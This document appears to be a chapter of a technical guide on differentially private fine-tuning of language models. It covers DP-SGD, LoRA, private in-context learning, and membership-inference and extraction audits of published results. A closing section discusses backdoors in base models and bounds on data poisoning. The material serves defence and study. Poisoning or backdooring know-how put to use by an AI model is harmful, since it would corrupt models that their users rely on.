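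Pr(model in S, with the letter) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, without the letter) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely with the letter as without it. A δ above zero allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. Teams usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later calculations can't weaken the guarantee if they don't use the private data, so the clinic can merge a privately trained adapter, publish it or let people query it without limit. It also explains that the privacy loss adds up when the same data is used more than once. Two adapters trained on the same letters with an ε of 3 each have a combined ε of up to 6.

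### What epsilon limits

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If δ is ignored, an attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. With an ε of 0.1 and a 1% false positive rate, an attack can find at most 1.1% of members, which is barely better than guessing.

When ε is 8, e^ε is 2,981, so this formula gives no useful limit. The swapped version of the definition gives a limit of 99.97%, which is almost no protection. Applying both limits at every threshold caps the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

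| ε | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.953 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

These are worst-case limits. A model trained with ε at 8 may leak very little, but only an audit can provide evidence of that.

### One private update

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each update has four steps:

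1. The training program computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every number in the sum and divides by the batch size. The optimiser then uses the result as usual.
4. An accounting program calculates the total ε so far, and training stops before it exceeds the chosen limit.

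Here is an invented example with two weights, two letters and a clipping limit of 1. The first letter's gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second letter's gradient, (0.3, −0.4), has length 0.5, so it stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise happens to be (−0.7, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.2, 0.9) and the average is (0.1, 0.45).

Noise can hide a letter's contribution only if that contribution has a known maximum size, which clipping sets. In this example, the noise is about as large as the signal. With 1,000 letters in the batch, the sum could be hundreds of times larger while the noise stayed the same. This is why *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) stresses the need for very large batches, which require a large enough dataset.

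If each of 1,000 updates has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. Better methods give a lower total because the noise is unlikely to help the attacker at every update. They also account for the random sampling of each batch, which leaves any given letter out of most updates.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and soft prompts

DP-SGD works with any method that trains weights. In full fine-tuning, it clips the gradient for the whole model and adds noise to it. With LoRA, it does this only for A and B, and with a soft prompt, only for the trained vectors.

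Training fewer weights saves memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, one full gradient takes 14 GB at 16 bits per number, so storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 32 would take 448 GB. With the rank-16 LoRA adapter described earlier, the gradients for the same batch would take about 2.6 GB. Some newer software can calculate how much to clip each example's gradient without storing them all, which makes full fine-tuning with differential privacy more practical.

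Training fewer weights also reduces the total amount of noise. The program adds noise to every trained weight, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the length of a clipped gradient never exceeds the limit. The noise is therefore about 32 times as long with 1 billion trained weights as with 1 million. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a paper on privately training a model on medical conversations, points out that the privacy guarantee does not depend on the number of weights. LoRA can still improve performance at the same ε by allowing larger batches and steadier training.

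*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Its adapter, TTLoRA, has only about 65,600 trained weights and reached a lower perplexity than ordinary LoRA at every ε tested, on both emails and news text. Full fine-tuning had the lowest perplexity without privacy, but its advantage was considerably smaller under private training.

An adapter needs enough capacity to learn the task, so training fewer weights is not always better. The starting point also matters, because an untrained prefix disrupts the base model, unlike an untrained LoRA adapter. When Marek and colleagues adapted Pythia 1B to a set of books, adding the untrained prefix raised the loss from 3.011 to 3.529. After training with ε at 0.1, the loss was still 3.387 with the prefix, compared with 3.013 with LoRA.

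A learning rate chosen for ordinary training may not suit private training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* keeps the learning rate low but raises LoRA's scaling constant α from 32 to 512. Each change to the matrices A and B then has a larger effect on the model's output, without adding noise to the gradients. However, the larger α also magnifies the effect of the existing noise, much as a higher learning rate would.

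### Private in-context learning

Private in-context learning adds noise to the model's answers, because a written prompt has no gradients to clip. Suppose a company has 400 private support tickets. It divides them into 100 prompts of four examples each and has the model label a new ticket once per prompt. It then counts the votes for "urgent" and "routine", adds noise to each count and returns the label with the higher noisy count.

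Each private ticket appears in only one prompt, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. Laplace noise is a common choice for counts. If the company adds it to each count with a scale of 20, each answer has an ε of 2/20 = 0.1. The company will then get the majority label about 94% of the time when the vote is 80 to 20, but only about 55% of the time when it is 52 to 48. The method therefore works best when most prompts agree.

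Each answer takes 100 calls to the model and uses some of the privacy budget. If the ε values of the answers are simply added, 100 answers would bring the total to 10. Marek and colleagues describe a family of methods, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), that can avoid this growth in ε. The company would use the noisy votes to label a small set of public tickets, then put those tickets in an ordinary prompt. Further queries would not add to ε because they would not use the private tickets.

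Voting is harder when the model writes free text, because there is no fixed set of labels to choose from. The privacy guarantee covers only what the answers reveal, not what a hosting company sees in the prompts.

### Membership attacks on privately trained models

Marek and colleagues attacked Pythia 1B after private training with each of four methods. The table shows the average AUC of the attack that uses a trained reference model. The data were chat summaries and German Wikipedia, which are unlike the pretraining data, and books, program code and emails, which are similar to it.

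| Method | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 8 | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 0.1 | Similar to pretraining data, ε = 8 | Similar to pretraining data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Output layer | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Without private training, these averages were all between 0.93 and 1.00. But seven of the eight figures for an ε of 0.1 are above the theoretical maximum of 0.525. The highest single result for Pythia 1B was 0.80, for full fine-tuning on program code, and the larger Pythia 1.4B reached 0.90 on German Wikipedia. If the private training worked correctly, these figures can't all measure leakage of individual records.

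The δ term cannot realistically explain the gap. Marek and colleagues do not give its value, but it would have to be at least 0.35 to allow an AUC of 0.80, and a δ that large would make the guarantee almost worthless.

The reference model is a more likely cause, since Marek and colleagues may have trained it on the test's non-members, the error described earlier. However, this could produce an AUC of 0.80 only if the reference model was trained without such strict privacy. If both models had an ε of 0.1, an attack using both could reach an AUC of at most 0.55.

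The way the data were split could also matter, because the guarantee covers one 256-token chunk, not a whole document. If all the chunks from a document were on the same side of the split, an attack could combine the evidence from them. With 14 chunks from one document, the effective ε would be 1.4 and the ceiling about 0.80. Other possible causes are a difference in content between members and non-members and a mistake in the private training.

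With the base model as the reference, the AUC at an ε of 0.1 was between 0.50 and 0.52 for every method and dataset, within the ceiling. At an ε of 8, it averaged 0.50 to 0.51 on data unlike the pretraining data. On similar data, it was 0.52 for LoRA, 0.55 for full fine-tuning and prefix tuning, and 0.58 for output-layer tuning. When Marek and colleagues used other pretrained models as references against full fine-tuning at an ε of 8, the AUC was between about 0.49 and 0.54.

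Private training greatly weakened this attack, but a stronger one might reveal more leakage. The figures from the trained reference model are mathematically possible at an ε of 8, but whatever inflated them at 0.1 may also have inflated them at 8, so they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Similar data and equal performance

Marek and colleagues conclude that data similar to the pretraining data leak more, even if those exact texts were not used in pretraining. At an ε of 8, the average AUC with the trained reference model was 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for the rest. Books from the pretraining set leaked about as much as other books from the same source.

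But the effect of similarity to the pretraining data depended heavily on the method. On similar data, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.90 for prefix tuning but fell from 0.87 to 0.70 for output-layer tuning. With the base model as the reference, the average AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.55. Similarity may therefore add some risk, but these figures do not establish how much.

They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at similar performance. On German Wikipedia with an ε of 8, LoRA had a perplexity of 14.27 and an AUC of 0.77, while full fine-tuning had a perplexity of 14.60 and an AUC of 0.82. On program code, both had a perplexity of 4.8, and the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. These results favour LoRA, but the AUCs come from the trained reference model, and both adapted models were worse on program code than the base model, which had a perplexity of about 4.7.

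### Extraction after private training

Without private training, prefix tuning was the method most open to extraction in the canary tests by Marek and colleagues. With private training, it was no longer clearly the most or the least vulnerable. The table shows the average exposure of canaries made from random tokens, where guessing gives about 1.44:

| Method | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 8 | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 0.1 | Similar to pretraining data, ε = 8 | Similar to pretraining data, ε = 0.1 |
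|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 3.74 |
| Output layer | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.76 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| LoRA | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Most of the figures are close to what guessing would produce, and the differences between methods are small. The exception is full fine-tuning on similar data at an ε of 0.1, where exposure was much higher than at an ε of 8. Canaries made from rare or common tokens showed the same pattern. Marek and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each ε, which may explain why stricter privacy did not reduce exposure.

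The high figure may be consistent with the guarantee. All the canaries in a test used the same ten tokens, which appeared in 1% of the training records. In a dataset of 10,000 records, 100 would contain these tokens. An ε of 0.1 for one record becomes an ε of up to 10 for 100 records together, which is too high to prevent the model from learning the tokens.

### Evidence from other attacks

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) reports similar tests on GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The tests used SPV-MIA, the membership attack that trains a reference model on text generated by the audited model. Without private training, the attack's AUC on GPT-2 XL was 0.978 for full fine-tuning, above 0.80 for LoRA, and about 0.60 for prefix tuning and P-tuning. With private training, it was about 0.58 for all four.

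Lowering ε further hardly changed the AUC. Du and colleagues suggest that even a little noise hides the signals the attack relies on. Another possibility is that some of the remaining 0.08 above guessing was not leakage. The members came from a news dataset's official training set and the non-members from its test set, and the two sets may have differed slightly. Testing whether a word-counting classifier can tell them apart could check this.

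They also planted about 92 copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in the training data, making up 0.25% of the examples. Without private training, models adapted with full fine-tuning or LoRA could output the code. Private training sharply reduced its exposure even with ε at 50. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at that level, especially for a sentence repeated that often, so DP-SGD can protect data much better in practice than it guarantees.

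Lu and colleagues found something similar on Llama 3.2 1B with private LoRA. At an ε of 10, their attacks performed close to random guessing. However, they trained for only three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is very low for LoRA, so the adapter may not have learned much that could leak.

### The cost in performance and computing

Private training usually makes a model less useful. Marek and colleagues got these results on chat summaries, where the base model's loss was 2.747:

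| Method | Loss without privacy | Loss at ε = 8 | Loss at ε = 0.1 | ROUGE-1 without privacy | ROUGE-1 at ε = 8 | ROUGE-1 at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.251 | 2.457 | 2.759 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 21.5 |
| Output layer | 2.354 | 2.454 | 2.761 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
| Prefix tuning | 2.311 | 2.451 | 2.778 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 12.3 |
| LoRA | 2.313 | 2.462 | 2.761 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 17.9 |

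At an ε of 8, each method kept between 58% and 75% of its improvement in loss. The losses are similar by design, so ROUGE-1 separates the methods better. LoRA and full fine-tuning did best on that measure.

At an ε of 0.1, every method had a higher loss than the base model on all six datasets. Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for effective protection, but here the clinic would have been better off using the base model unchanged, which would also have leaked nothing from its letters. A larger dataset might allow useful training at a low ε, because bigger batches would reduce the effect of the noise.

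Even at an ε of 8, training clearly helped only on the chat summaries. The loss stayed within 0.006 of the base model's on German Wikipedia, and it rose with every method on emails and program code. Before using a privately trained model, a team should therefore compare it with the untouched base model.

Du and colleagues found that prefix tuning lost the most performance under private training, particularly on GPT-2 XL. They recommend full fine-tuning if the team has the resources, LoRA if performance is the main concern, and P-tuning if privacy matters more. They tried only a few settings for each method, though, and Marek and colleagues got a much better result with prefix tuning at an ε of 8 on chat summaries. More careful tuning may explain some of the difference.

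LoRA does not eliminate the performance loss from private training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which private LoRA training lowered scores on language-understanding tests by several points. It attributes the loss partly to the base model, since noise can damage useful abilities learned in pretraining.

The computing time varies with the data and settings. In the tests by Marek and colleagues, private training of Pythia 1B took 18 to 20 minutes with full fine-tuning, 16 to 18 with prefix tuning, 5 to 16 with LoRA and 3 to 5 with output-layer tuning. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports about 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU for each privately fine-tuned model.

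Hyperparameter tuning is a less obvious source of privacy loss, because every trial run uses the private data again. Twenty trials with an ε of 1 each could add up to a total ε of 20, although better accounting can reduce this. Tuning on public data first avoids much of the problem. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that settings chosen for the best performance at a fixed ε often increase measured leakage, so the final model still needs an audit.

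### What the guarantee leaves out

**Pretraining data.** Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If a patient's letter in that data was also on a public website, the base model may already have memorised it. *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations* cites a 2024 paper by Tramèr and colleagues that raised this concern about models pretrained on "public" data and then adapted privately.

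Later training may not remove what the base model has memorised. Marek and colleagues tested Pythia 1B on 505 passages that a larger Pythia model was known to have memorised. After most kinds of adaptation, Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning with an ε of 0.1 reduced the number to about 430. Pretraining with differential privacy would protect this data too, and Google's VaultGemma is one model trained that way.

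**Facts repeated across records.** If one patient has ten letters in the data, an ε of 1 for each letter becomes an ε of up to 10 for the patient. Splitting long letters into chunks causes the same problem. The clinic should define a "record" as everything about one patient and clip each patient's total contribution. This still does not fully protect a fact that also appears in other people's records, such as a family illness mentioned in relatives' letters.

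**Backdoors.** Differential privacy does not remove a backdoor from a base model, but it limits what a dishonest publisher can learn about the user's data by tampering with the model, because the guarantee holds for any starting weights. For this protection to be meaningful, the user has to clip the gradients and add the noise with trusted software, and ε has to be low enough.

The guarantee also limits the effect of poisoned examples, but the limit weakens quickly as their number grows. Ignoring δ, k poisoned examples can multiply the average attack success rate by at most e^(kε). With ε at 0.1 and a success rate of 2% without poison, 25 poisoned examples could raise the rate to at most about 24%. The formula gives no useful limit for 250 poisoned examples at the same ε, or for even one at an ε of 8. Clipping and noise might weaken a backdoor more than the formula guarantees, but a team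 would have to test that. A team training on a few hundred examples is also unlikely to get a useful model at an ε of 0.1, so it still needs to check the data for poison.
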